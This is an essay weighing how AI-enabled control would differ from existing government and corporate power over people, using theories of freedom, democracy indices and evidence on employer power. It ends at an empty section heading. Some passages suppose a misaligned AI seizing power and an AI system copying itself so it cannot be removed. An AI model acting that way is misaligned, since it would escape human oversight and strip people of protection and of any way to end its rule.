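# How far AI-enabled control would differ from existing state and corporate power over people

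## What is being compared, and what would count as a difference?

AI-enabled control is power over people that depends on advanced artificial intelligence, whether humans or AI systems direct it. Some people worry that governments will use it to watch everyone, that a handful of people will use it to seize a country, or that AI systems will themselves end up in charge. A common reply is that all this could happen but would change little for most people. On this view, governments, large firms and rich individuals already rule them, and they have no say in what those rulers do.

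Whether that is right depends partly on facts about present institutions and partly on what one means by freedom.

### The sceptical claim

*What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?* makes a sharp version of this reply. The post, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, argues that nation-states and multinational firms are already superhuman agents whose motives often diverge from everyone else's, and that they have enslaved and murdered millions of people. The writer expects the first dangerous AI to look much like a typical multinational, paying humans to act for it in the world, and says the biggest potential difference is "not of kind but of quantity".

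Sceptics can also argue that frightening amounts of power have usually been in unpredictable hands throughout civilisation, so an AI ruler would be a familiar kind of danger. They can add that people have limited control even in democracies. If most citizens wanted a particular company to switch off a particular data centre, they could not reliably make that happen, and certainly not quickly, because legal protections and procedures stand in the way. A very large majority that cared a great deal could probably get a law passed, but few people are ever in such a majority on the question that matters most to them. It is therefore fair to ask how much control people now have that they could lose to AI.

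Put as an argument, the claim runs roughly like this:

1. Most people have no effective control over the governments, firms and rich individuals that shape their lives.
2. Under AI-enabled control, they would have no effective control over whoever or whatever ruled them.
3. As far as a person's freedom goes, one ruler they cannot control is much like another.
4. So AI-enabled control would change little for most people.

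Premise 1 is a factual question of degree. The argument depends most on Premise 3, which gets the least defence. Commenters on the forum post challenged it. They argued that states and corporations rely on humans and so have no incentive to get rid of them, that competing factions within them fail to coordinate, and that other states and firms hold them in check. If those things limit what rulers do, two unelected rulers can still treat people very differently.

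The forum post also does not fully support dismissing concerns about AI. Its writer asks why effective altruists spend so little effort on the "equally concerning" mega-corporation, without concluding that AI is harmless. If AI resembles big firms, that is as good a reason to fear firms more as to fear AI less. Calling the difference one of "quantity" does not show that it is unimportant, since a fine of ten pounds and a fine of ten million also differ only in quantity.

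### Three cases

"Advanced AI" here means AI systems that can do, cheaply and in bulk, most of the thinking work for which rulers now depend on people: administering, watching, planning, persuading, and directing machines and weapons. As of October 2026, AI systems do some of this work, including writing software and carrying out research tasks, mostly with people directing them. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he thinks some form of "superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability, will very likely arrive in under twenty years. This is one person's forecast, and the comparison does not depend on a date. It only supposes that advanced AI arrives.

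Advanced AI could change who holds power over people, and how, in three quite different ways.

Existing governments and firms could use AI-enabled control. Ministries, shareholders, courts and elections would remain, and the people running them would have better tools. Some of this has begun. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that advertising and social media algorithms already let companies influence how users think and behave, and that users cannot hold them to account for it. Ball worries about "power imbalances" if AI companies reach market values of $50 trillion. Sceptics who doubt that AI-enabled control would be different have their strongest case here, because the ruler stays the same.

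A small group, such as military officers, a faction of a ruling party or the executives of a company, could take power by using AI systems to do what thousands of soldiers and officials would otherwise have to agree to do. The new rulers would be human and have familiar motives, but they may have removed the courts, parliaments and rival offices that limited the old ones. We can therefore infer little about life under this group from evidence that people live tolerably under today's states.

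AI systems could hold power themselves, either because people handed it over or because a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend) took it. Philosophers disagree about whether this could be called domination. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that algorithms have no will of their own and so cannot dominate anyone, and that government by algorithm could reduce domination under the right conditions. They allow that a bank's lending algorithm might transmit the will of its creators. Their argument fits a lending formula well, but it fits an AI system that makes plans and pursues goals much less well. Some philosophers also doubt that domination requires a will at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Václav Havel's example of a grocer in communist Czechoslovakia who puts the regime's slogans in his shop window.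 On one reading, the system dominates him through its officials, but no particular official does.

An answer for one of these cases need not hold for the others, as the commenters' three limits show. A government that uses AI to inspect tax returns still needs taxpayers, has departments that disagree and faces rival states. A junta with an automated army may no longer need the population, but its members can still turn on one another. AI systems in power might have no need of people, no internal factions and no strong rival, though the commenter who expected them to coordinate so well gave no argument for it. The sceptic could therefore be right about the tax office and badly wrong about the AI ruler. Equally, people who are worried about AI cannot treat a frightening story about misaligned systems as evidence of what a health ministry will do with a chatbot.

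### Three measures of freedom

Non-interference is probably the measure most people would use first. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin counted a person as free to the degree that no other human being interferes with their activity. Interference means actually blocking, punishing or forcing a person's choice. Suppose a woman plans to attend a demonstration. If the police turn her back at the station or fine her afterwards, they interfere with her. If she stays at home with flu, nobody has made her less free. Her de facto freedom is what she can do without anyone stopping or punishing her, whatever the law says.

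Berlin concluded from this that how far a government interferes with me is a separate question from who governs me. A liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects a wide area of personal freedom, while a democracy might take a great deal away. This gives the sceptic philosophical support, because a change of ruler is not in itself a loss on this measure. It is no reassurance either, since the outcome depends on how the new ruler behaves. Berlin also thought that the wish to take part in governing one's own life may be as deep as the wish to be left alone, though he insisted that the two wishes are different.

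Non-domination is the measure of Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton who revived the Roman republican idea of a free person. Pettit (1996), in *Freedom as Antipower*, set out three conditions, which Hamilton quotes. One party dominates another to the extent that

1. it has the capacity to interfere,
2. it can do so at will and with impunity, and
3. the interference would fall on choices that the other party could otherwise make.

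Nothing in the list requires anyone to interfere. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the case of an employer who can fire staff for speaking out for or against the government. At election time the employer lets them say what they like, but they still speak only with the employer's permission. Berlin pictured freedom as open doors, and Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must be no doorkeeper able to shut them.

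Domination comes in degrees on Pettit's account, so the sceptic cannot win just by pointing out that almost everybody lives within reach of somebody who could hurt them. The degree depends on how hard or risky it would be for the stronger party to interfere, how it could do so, and whether its advantage is lasting or a matter of momentary luck. People have enough protection, even if it is not total, when they pass Pettit's "eyeball test", which means they can look others in the eye without the others' power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. Social norms can supply some of that protection where the law does not. But Pettit grants the sceptic one large point, that any state strong enough to protect its citizens from one another is likely to be strong enough to dominate them unless something holds it back.

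Pettit also counts more than coercion by police and bailiffs as interference. He includes deceiving people about their options and manipulating how they see those options. If he is right, a persuasive machine can interfere with someone without any physical force.

Effective freedom means having the money, health, time and options to act on one's choices. It is close to what the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls positive freedom, which she describes as "a rich set of opportunities effectively accessible" (quoted in emptywheel's *Freedom and Equality*, 2019). The economist Amartya Sen based his "capability" approach on the similar idea that we should ask what people are actually able to do and be.

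In *Freedom and Money*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen describes a healthy woman who cannot afford the train fare to visit her sister in Glasgow. Berlin would say that she lacks the means to go, not the freedom. Cohen thinks this is a mistake even by Berlin's own standard, because other people are preventing her from going. If she tries to board without a ticket, somebody will stop her or throw her off, whereas if she could pay, they would let her travel. Similarly, if officials turn away one airline passenger for lacking a passport and another for lacking a ticket, it would be odd to call only the first unfree.

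If Cohen is right that poverty is exposure to interference, a fair count of present unfreedom has to include much that does not appear in a country's laws. This supports premise 1 of the sceptic's argument. But Cohen's reasoning covers only money. Illness and ignorance can also limit what a person can do, even when nobody interferes, and to account for them we need Sen's broader question.

The three measures can give different results for the same person. A tenant might have a landlord who can evict her whenever he likes, for any reason, but who never visits unasked, mends the boiler the same day, and has not raised the rent in years. By non-interference, she is as free as a tenant can be. By non-domination, she is not free in her choice to stay, because all three of Pettit's conditions hold, and she may well keep quiet about the damp to avoid displeasing him. Her effective freedom depends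 on things outside the landlord's control, such as her wages and the number of empty flats in town.

If she instead had a fussy landlord who inspected twice a year and forbade pets, in a city where only a tribunal could order an eviction, she would suffer more interference but less domination. A person could reasonably prefer either flat, but someone who says that nothing changes when she moves from one to the other has considered at most one of these measures. Even if unused power does no harm, as a sceptic may argue, a kind landlord can sell the building, fall ill or leave it to a relative, and whoever takes over may use that power.

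### Five tests

The five tests below turn the measures into questions that evidence can answer, both for present institutions and for each of the three cases. The results do not add up to a score. Pettit concedes that judging how free someone is across all their choices is complicated, and a ruler could easily do better on one test and worse on another. A long list of present unfreedoms does not settle the comparison by itself either, because, as Cohen remarks, every form of society grants some freedoms and withholds others. The sceptic is right if advanced AI would leave most people about where they now stand on all five tests. Effective freedom has no test of its own because it bears on several of them. For example, people need money both to hire a lawyer and to move away.

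1. How often does anyone interfere with people? This covers arrests, fines, dismissals, confiscations and blocked websites. A low count can mislead. Cohen notes that a person who expects to be stopped may never try, and then there is nothing to record.

2. Can people contest the interference? They might have a court, an election, a union, a newspaper or a complaints office that works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) describes the opposite condition, in which a person's welfare hangs on other people's decision and they have no legal or physical recourse, nor even mutual friends who might put in a word. For a loan that an algorithm refuses, the test is whether the customer can get the bank to look again.

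3. Do the powerful need them? Ordinary people have leverage when they can withhold something that those in power want, such as work, taxes, votes, purchases, military service or plain obedience. Leverage can protect people who have no rights on paper, because mistreating them costs the ruler something.

4. How far does power reach into daily life? An emperor whose officials visit a village once a year may have unlimited authority and very little reach. Hamilton's example at the other end is a man shopping online for an engagement ring, who has to browse in private mode so that targeted advertisements on other devices do not give away the surprise. No official has threatened him with anything, and still he has rearranged a small part of his life around a company's software.

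5. Can people escape the power, or end it? Exit means leaving a ruler, employer or service for another at a bearable cost. Where nobody can leave, what matters is whether the arrangement can end. Pettit separates the mugger, whose power lasts as long as the alley is empty, from the party whose advantage is built into law or wealth. At the far end lies lock-in, a state of affairs that has become very hard to reverse for a very long time. Every human dictator so far has been mortal. An AI system that can copy itself, with its aims and memories intact, might not be.

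## How much freedom from their governments do people have now?

Most people today live under governments they cannot remove in a fair election. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts 74% of the world's population, or 6 billion people, in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50% in 2005. Only 7% live in liberal democracies, where elections are free and fair, parliament and the courts restrain the government, and the law protects civil liberties.

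This seems to support the sceptic's first premise, that most people have no effective control over their rulers. But "autocracy" covers governments as different as India's and North Korea's. A person can also have almost no control over a government and still be fairly safe from it.

### Three indices

The *Democracy Report* comes from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on over 4,200 scholars and country experts to measure more than 600 attributes of democracy. V-Dem sorts countries into four groups. Closed autocracies, where 28% of people live, hold no multiparty elections for the executive. Electoral autocracies (46%) hold them, but without enough fairness or freedom of speech and association to give voters a real choice. Electoral democracies (19%) do give voters that choice, and liberal democracies also have restraints on government.

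Both headline figures depend heavily on how a few large countries are classified. Our World in Data lists India's 1.4 billion people among those who have lost democratic rights. They account for about 17 of the 74 percentage points, and so for most of the rise since 2005. The United States dropped out of the liberal group in 2025. Nord and colleagues say that it and the United Kingdom might still belong there, and counting both as liberal would raise the 7% to about 12%.

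Freedom House, an American non-profit, scores each country out of 100 in *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026). Its analysts answer 25 published questions (Freedom House, 2026) and award up to four points for each. Ten questions are about political rights, such as whether voters chose the head of government in a fair election. The other fifteen are about civil liberties, such as whether people can talk politics in a restaurant without fearing arrest. The analysts put more weight on what happens in practice than on legal guarantees. They start from last year's score and usually change it only if something happened, which makes the series steady but perhaps slow to register gradual change. The share of people living in "Free" countries has fallen from 46% to 21% in two decades, according to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). India again explains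 much of the fall, since Freedom House moved it from Free to Partly Free for 2020.

Two think tanks that favour free markets, the Cato Institute in Washington and the Fraser Institute in Canada, publish a third index. The *Human Freedom Index* (Vásquez, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) defines freedom as "the absence of coercive constraint", which is close to Berlin's non-interference. It combines 87 indicators in twelve areas, including religion, movement, personal relationships, property rights and sound money. Elections are not one of the twelve, so a country ruled by Berlin's liberal-minded despot could in principle score well. But the report finds a strong positive relationship between freedom and democracy, which suggests that such despots are rare.

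Reportedly, 13.8% of people live in the freest quarter of jurisdictions and 39.4% in the least free quarter. Some quarter of jurisdictions must always come last, so these figures measure how unevenly freedom is spread, not how much there is.

| Country | Regime type, 2025 (Nord and colleagues) | Score out of 100, 2025 (Freedom House) | Rank out of 165, 2023 (Vásquez and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
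| United States | Electoral democracy | 81 | 15 |
| South Africa | Electoral democracy | 81 | 71 |
| Brazil | Electoral democracy | 73 | 66 |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 62 | 110 |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 12 | 152 |
| China | Closed autocracy | 9 | 149 |

The three indices agree more about the extremes than about the middle. Freedom House's scores range from 0 for South Sudan to 100 for Finland. It puts India and Russia 50 points apart, a much bigger gap than the one between India and the United States, yet V-Dem places India and Russia in the same category. The indices support the view that most people live under governments with serious democratic faults, but not that all these people are about equally unfree.

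All three also show freedom declining. Freedom House recorded losses in 54 countries in 2025 and gains in 35, the twentieth year running in which losses outnumbered gains. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries becoming more autocratic, home to 41% of the world's people, and 18 becoming more democratic. On the Cato and Fraser scale, which runs from 0 to 10, the average fell from 6.97 in 2019 to 6.81 in 2023. Part of that drop came during the pandemic, but the Cato Institute's *Human Freedom Index 2025* (2025) dates the population-weighted peak to 2005–2007, more than a decade before the pandemic began.

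Freedom has declined, but 76 of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005 kept that rating throughout. The decline had little to do with AI. Its causes included coups, wars and elected leaders who dismantled the checks on their own power, so some of what people fear from AI-enabled control might have happened anyway.

### What the indices leave out

None of these indices gives much weight to money, work or private power, though Freedom House comes closest. Its analysts consider whether employers control how their workers vote, whether unions can strike, and whether firms withhold wages or monopolies shut people out. But these issues fall mainly under three of its 25 questions, which are together worth at most 12 points out of 100 and also cover other matters, such as interference by the army or a foreign power. A country could therefore leave millions of people too poor to act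 on their rights and lose very few points.

Freedom House's scores measure political rights and civil liberties, not effective freedom. South Africa may illustrate the difference. It scores 81, the same as the United States, although around a third of its workforce is unemployed.

The 74% and the 7% come from V-Dem's electoral and liberal measures. V-Dem also collects data on how equally a society distributes resources and access to power, from which it builds a separate "egalitarian" index.

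The *Human Freedom Index* goes furthest in the other direction. The size of government is one of its twelve areas, so high taxes and public spending lower a country's rating, but the poverty that such spending might relieve does not count. Strict rules on hiring and firing also lower a country's rating for regulation, so a law that stopped Pettit's employer from sacking staff for their political views could reduce the country's score. If Cohen is right that a person without the fare is exposed to interference from the ticket inspector, the index misses much of the interference that poor people face.

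These gaps mostly support the sceptic's case. The indices measure little besides freedom from the state, so a citizen of a country with a perfect score may still be bullied by an employer.

### Do citizens of democracies steer policy?

A sceptic living in a democracy can accept everything so far and still reply that free elections give ordinary people no say. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the American political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page.

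Gilens and Page used survey questions that asked Americans whether they favoured or opposed a specific change in national policy. The data cover 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002, according to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters. For each question, Gilens and Page estimated support for the change among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people richer than 90% of the population, their stand-in for the economic elite. They also worked out which of 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed each change. Then they checked whether the government had adopted it within four years.

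Gilens and Page found that policy changes were more likely to happen when average citizens favored them, and the same was true for affluent Americans and for interest groups. But average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so this does not show whose preferences made the difference. Gilens and Page therefore put all three groups' preferences into a single regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each while holding the other two fixed. The coefficient was 0.76 for affluent Americans, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens, the last of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

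Once you know what affluent Americans and interest groups want, knowing what the median American wants barely improves your guess about what the government will do. As support for a policy among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five, its chance of adoption rose from about 18% to about 45%. The chance stayed near 30% regardless of what average citizens thought. The Systemic Justice Project (2014), which reported the 45% figure, suggested that "oligarchy" would be a fair name for such a system. Business interest groups had more influence than those with a mass membership.

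Gilens and Page claimed that average citizens have little or no *independent* influence, but often get their way because affluent people happen to agree with them. People often misread this result as showing that average citizens rarely get what they want.

Peter Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), argued that the middle class and the affluent agree more than the gaps in their support for policies suggest. Suppose 60% of the middle class and 75% of the affluent support one policy, while 30% and 45% support another. The groups differ by 15 points on each policy but rank the two in the same order, so a government that listened to only one group would give priority to the first policy, whichever group it chose. Enns found that this was the usual pattern. Even where the groups' levels of support diverged, policy was about what one would expect if politicians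 had followed the middle class.

Bashir (2015) ran simulations which suggested that the regression tends to understate the influence of average citizens, partly because their preferences are so closely correlated with those of the affluent. He also pointed out that the model explains only around 7% of the variation in outcomes. He found that when average and affluent Americans disagreed, each group got its way about equally often.

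In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien used the same data to count how often the middle class and the rich disagreed. Majorities of the two groups were on the same side in about nine cases out of ten. The rich got their way on 53% of the 185 policies where the majorities were opposed, but policies that only the poor supported passed less than a fifth of the time.

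Gilens answered Enns in a reply whose title refers to the insufficiency of "democracy by coincidence". Both sides seem to be partly right. The critics have shown that middle-class Americans seldom lose out to affluent ones in practice, which weakens the case for calling the country an oligarchy based on this dataset. But they have not shown that the middle class has power of its own. Someone who gets what she wants because a richer person wants it too is like the tenant with the kindly landlord, in that she does well for as long as the richer person agrees with her.

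The data also limit what either side can conclude. They end in 2002. People at the 90th percentile of income are well-paid professionals, not billionaires, so we can learn little about the very rich from their 53% win rate, and the political spending of the very rich is a separate issue. The surveys also cover only questions that pollsters thought worth asking, so they miss anything that powerful people kept off the agenda.

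Studies from outside the United States suggest that unequal political influence has causes other than American campaign finance. *Not Just Money* (2021), by Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer, applied a similar approach to Germany between 1980 and 2013 and found that policy there also followed the preferences of better-off groups more closely than those of worse-off ones. Private donations matter much less in German politics, so the inequality there must have other causes, perhaps including who becomes a politician and who votes. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024), by Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell, drew on data from many countries and found that the rich had slightly more influence over policy.

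Even if these biases vanished and every citizen had equal influence, one voter among a hundred million would almost never change an outcome, and policy would go against her whenever most people disagreed with her. The sceptic's premise that ordinary individuals do not control their government would therefore be true even in a perfect democracy. This makes the premise hard to deny but also less alarming, because if people in Denmark are freer than people in Belarus, it cannot be because each Dane controls the Danish state.

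### Influence and protection

Influence over policy is the ability to get a government to do what you want. Protection is whatever stops a government from doing certain things to you, even things it badly wants to do. A person can have one with hardly any of the other, and most people in liberal democracies owe their freedom from government much more to protection than to influence.

A single prisoner can challenge the government in court, while an election needs millions of people to act together. Under habeas corpus, an old procedure in English and American law, she can ask a judge to make the government show a legal reason for holding her. If it cannot, she goes free, even if she is unpopular or the president wants her held.

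Elections protect people indirectly. A minister thinking of confiscating someone's house has to consider how other homeowners will vote, even if the victim never votes. This works badly for people whom most voters dislike, which is one reason to have courts as well. A free press makes abuses riskier for officials by publicizing them, and it often gives lawyers and opposition politicians evidence. Where powers are divided, the government may need a legislature to pass a statute, a prosecutor to bring a charge, a judge to accept it and a jury to convict before it can lawfully imprison a critic, and each of them can refuse.

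Divided powers also make it harder for citizens to get what they want. In Gilens and Page's data, even changes that 80% of the public favoured came about only around 43% of the time. The vetoes that frustrate majorities also slow down a government that wants to harm someone, so people who want a more responsive government and dissidents who fear it could reasonably disagree about the value of an upper house.

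The case of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University in Massachusetts, involved most of these protections. She had co-written an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. In March 2025 plain-clothes immigration officers arrested her in the street, and the government moved her to a detention centre in Louisiana. As a foreigner she could not vote, and she had no public office or fortune. But a security camera had filmed the arrest, the footage reached the national news, and her lawyers filed a habeas petition. In May a federal judge in Vermont ordered her release on bail, and the government complied.

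She had by then spent more than six weeks in detention, and the order did not end the attempt to deport her or undo the effect on others. Freedom House lists the punishment of peaceful speech by noncitizens among the reasons for the lower American score, because it discouraged other people from speaking. She therefore had some protection from the government, though it was slow and incomplete, but no influence over American policy.

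In El Salvador, legal protection against the government failed. According to Freedom House, the Supreme Court frequently ruled against President Nayib Bukele during his first years in office, and he often defied it. In 2021 he used an enlarged majority in the legislature to replace the attorney general and every member of the court's Constitutional Chamber with loyalists. The new judges soon set aside the constitutional ban on re-election, and in 2025 the legislature abolished term limits. That year the authorities also persecuted prominent academics and seized land without compensation. People whose land was seized could still go to court, but the president's allies had chosen the judges who would make the final decision on their constitutional rights.

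Salvadoran voters gave Bukele his majority. His supporters may even have gained influence over policy as they lost protection from the government, and they might not notice the loss until they needed a judge. V-Dem's data show a similar but much less severe pattern in the United States. Nord and colleagues found that the measure of the legislature's constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over a century, while the measures of elections stayed stable.

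### How much of the sceptical claim survives?

For a citizen of a liberal democracy, the claim is right about influence but mostly wrong about protection. She has almost no say over what her government does, somewhat less if she is poor, and what she gets may depend on richer people wanting it too. But there are many things the government cannot easily do to her, and she needs no influence to have these protections. The sceptic overlooks them in moving from "she cannot control her rulers" to "one uncontrollable ruler is much like another". AI-enabled control that left the courts, elections and press working might change little for her. If it removed them, she would lose most of what separates her from the Salvadoran farmer, even though she had almost no influence to begin with.

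The claim is much closer to true for people who live in autocracies. China sentenced the citizen journalist Zhang Zhan to four years in prison in September 2025, after she had finished an earlier sentence in 2024. In Azerbaijan, only members of a bar association that takes orders from the justice ministry may represent clients in court, and nearly all the independent human rights lawyers have lost the right to practise. People in these countries lack both influence over their government and protection from it, and they might reasonably wonder what they would lose under a new ruler who was no crueller than the old one.

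People living under autocracy still have something to lose. Most of them live in electoral autocracies, where opposition parties, some newspapers and a few independent judges may survive, but governments can eliminate these too. There were thirteen more closed autocracies in 2025 than in 2019. Autocracies also end. Of the countries that Freedom House rated Not Free in 2005, 29% have not stayed in that category. Syria has, but even its score rose by five points in 2025 as it began to recover from decades of rule by one family. People living under a dictator today have some prospect, however distant, of seeing the dictatorship end, and they would lose that prospect under a ruler who could not be removed from power.

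## How much power do employers, platforms and the very rich have over people now?

Private institutions can punish people, as governments can. An employer can take away someone's income, and an online marketplace can close a seller's shop, without first convincing a judge. Habeas corpus and the other key protections in liberal democracies mostly restrain the state, so how badly off people are under private power depends on what else restrains it.

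### Can workers just quit?

In *Private Government* (2017), Elizabeth Anderson argues that most American workers already live under a dictatorship, the firm that employs them. In her account, the firm controls their working conditions and much of their life outside work. It does not answer to them, and they can leave only for another firm run the same way. She calls it communist because it owns all the productive property. She calls it "private" because its rulers treat their decisions as none of the subjects' business, not because it is in the private sector. An absolute monarchy would also be a private government, and a firm whose workers elected half the board would be less of one.

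Her argument rests on American law. Under "employment at will", a firm can dismiss a worker for any reason except those the law forbids, such as race or union organising. Few workers negotiate this, since it is the default. Her examples include two that Cetty recounts in *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government‘*. Ford once made pay depend on whether workers kept their homes clean and stayed sober, and sent supervisors round unannounced to check. Penn State University threatened to charge staff $100 a month more for health insurance if they did not answer questions about their sexual and reproductive lives. The university suspended the charge in 2013 after staff protested, so publicity does restrain some employers.

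In *When the Market Was "Left"*, Anderson also explains how workers lost a protection they once had. In a small workshop, the master worked beside his journeymen, so he could not make them work in conditions that he would not put up with himself. Factory owners did not share the work, and conditions got much worse. A new way of producing things was enough to remove the protection, without the repeal of any law.

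The economist Tyler Cowen (2015), in *Tanner lecture comment*, replied to Anderson that he does not worry much about the dictatorial power of companies if workers can easily leave, because firms compete for staff and those with a reputation for bullying find it harder to recruit. He doubted that many employers have "monopsony" power, which is the power an employer gets from having few competitors for workers. Even those that do, he argued, might use it to pay people less and not to boss them around more. Cowen also thought that employers' discretion over firing often protects other workers, for example from a colleague who posts racist comments online, and he complained that Anderson never says how many arbitrary firings there are.

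Economists can estimate how easily workers can leave their jobs by using the wage markdown, the ratio of what one more worker adds to a firm's revenue to what the firm pays that worker. *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein, 2022) finds an average markdown of 1.53 in administrative data on American factories.

Suppose an additional worker would bring in $30 an hour for a factory. If employers had to compete hard for her, they would bid her wage up to $30. With a markdown of 1.53, she gets $30 ÷ 1.53, or about $19.60, which is 65% of what she brings in. Over a year of 2,000 hours, the difference is about $20,800. Not all of this is profit, because the factory has to pay for its buildings and machines out of it. And not every worker would get $30 if the markdowns vanished, because firms would then hire different numbers of people.

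In the simplest model of monopsony, we can also infer from the markdown how readily people leave. CEPR, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a labour supply elasticity of 9, which means that a firm cutting wages by 1% loses 9% of its workers. That firm will pay 90% of what the last worker hired brings in. By the same formula, a firm that pays 65% would lose only about 2% of its workers after a 1% wage cut.

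Cowen is right that large firms pay more, but this supports his argument less than it seems to. *Markup or markdown*, a working paper based on US Census data, reports that larger firms have larger markdowns, meaning that their workers get a smaller share of what they produce. These firms can still pay more if their workers produce a lot more. A warehouse worker who earns more than she could elsewhere nearby also has more to lose if her boss turns against her.

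Contracts can also make it harder to leave a job. Cetty cites a survey in which 18% of American workers, roughly 28 million people, were under a noncompete agreement, which stops them from joining a rival firm. More than 30% of people with noncompetes first heard about them after accepting the job. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of these agreements in 2024, but a court struck down the ban and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

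This evidence weakens the claim that workers can just quit. Cowen grants that many workers would lose too much by leaving their jobs, though he largely blames government policies that tie health insurance and immigration status to particular employers. But a markdown measures pay, and an underpaid worker may still have a boss who leaves her alone. Cowen may well be right that abusive interference is uncommon, but he has less of an answer to the concern about domination, since an employer who is tolerant because staff are hard to find may be less tolerant in a recession.

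Anderson's description also fits the United States better than it fits most other rich countries. In Germany and France, employers generally need a reason for dismissal that they can defend in a labour court. German law also gives workers seats on the boards of large companies, the reform Anderson likes best. Cowen cites a study estimating that these seats reduce shareholder value by 26%. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, found no such loss, but also little effect on wages.

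### Politics at work, and forced labour

Employers can also use their power over workers' income to influence how those workers vote. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez commissioned a telephone survey of more than 1,000 American employees in 2015, which he describes in Scholars Strategy Network's *When Bosses Recruit Employees into Politics*. A quarter said their bosses had tried to engage them in politics. Much of this was harmless, such as reminders to register to vote. But about 7% of all respondents had received messages that made them uncomfortable or that threatened plant closures, layoffs or shorter hours. Because the sample was small, the true figure could be from 3% to 10% of employees, or 4 to 14 million people.

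In 2012 an Ohio coal mine made its workers attend a rally for Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential candidate, without pay. Federal law does not protect private employees who refuse such requests, although some states do, and Oregon forbids compulsory political meetings at work. Brancaccio and Rosas (2024) note in *When companies tell employees who to vote for* that businesses may still legally pressure their staff in this way, and that companies say unions do it too. The main limit on this power is the secret ballot, which meant that nobody could check how the miners voted.

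Being able to find another job seems to make workers less cautious. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Power and politics in the U.S. workplace*, 28% of workers who said they could find a comparable job talked about politics with colleagues at least once a week, compared with 16% of those who said it would be very difficult. The two groups may differ in other ways, but this is what we would expect if people who need their jobs watch what they say.

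In the worst cases, people are forced to work. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, defines forced labour as work that people do involuntarily and under threat of a penalty. In its latest global estimate, made with the human rights group Walk Free and the UN's migration agency, 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021. According to Altiorem's *Global estimates of modern slavery*, 17.3 million of them worked in sectors such as farming, construction and manufacturing, 6.3 million were in commercial sexual exploitation, and 3.9 million were forced to work by states. Private actors were responsible for the first two groups, which make up about 86% of the total, a share that JURIST's *UN agency reports forced labor generates US$236B illegal profits per year* (2024) also reports.

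This is strong evidence for the sceptic's view that private power can be as brutal as a government's. But forced labour is a crime almost everywhere, and migrants, who often cannot safely go to the police, are three times as likely as other workers to be subjected to it. A better-functioning state would free many of these people, so although governments threaten freedom, they are also one of people's main protections against employers.

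### Software as a supervisor

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers. It is an everyday example of existing institutions using new tools to exercise power they already had. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and published the results in 2025. OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* gives the share of managers whose firms use each type of tool:

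| | Any tool | Instructing workers | Monitoring workers | Evaluating workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These numbers are less dramatic than they sound, because they count even programs that draw up shift rotas, and the tools need not use AI. But more than three-quarters of the American managers said that their firms had at least ten of the fifteen tools in the survey, which included tools for tracking workers' location and analysing the tone of their calls and emails. Across all countries, tools that punish poor work were less common (14%) than tools that reward good work (23%).

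Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used such tools had some concern about them. The most common concern, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable when the software got a decision wrong. Almost as many said they could not follow its reasoning, or that it did not adequately protect workers' health. Workers would probably struggle to contest a decision that their manager cannot explain.

Evidence from workers shows what they experience better than managers' accounts do. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Reuben Binns and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers who had obtained their own data from the company. After Uber introduced an algorithm that varies fares and pay from trip to trip, the drivers' average hourly earnings fell, and Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%. On some trips it took more than half. Uber disputes these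 findings, and drivers who volunteer their data may not be typical. A 2022 paper by Daniel Ravid and colleagues pooled earlier studies of electronic monitoring, covering more than 23,000 workers. Monitored workers were slightly more stressed and slightly less satisfied, and they performed no better. These are small average effects, so monitoring probably makes little difference to many people and a large difference to some.

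European law forbids some of this. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. EU data protection law also lets people object, with some exceptions, to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Several drivers used this law against Uber, and in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court agreed that the company had dismissed them automatically, with only token human involvement. A newer directive on platform work, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a platform worker.

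The United States has what the OECD calls a patchwork of agency enforcement and state and local rules. California, for example, forbids warehouse quotas that stop workers from taking breaks or going to the toilet. Much therefore depends on what workers will accept. In the four European countries and Japan, staff resistance was the second most common reason managers gave for their firms not adopting these tools, after cost. In the United States, where unions are weaker, the second most common reason was a lack of skills.

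### Losing an account

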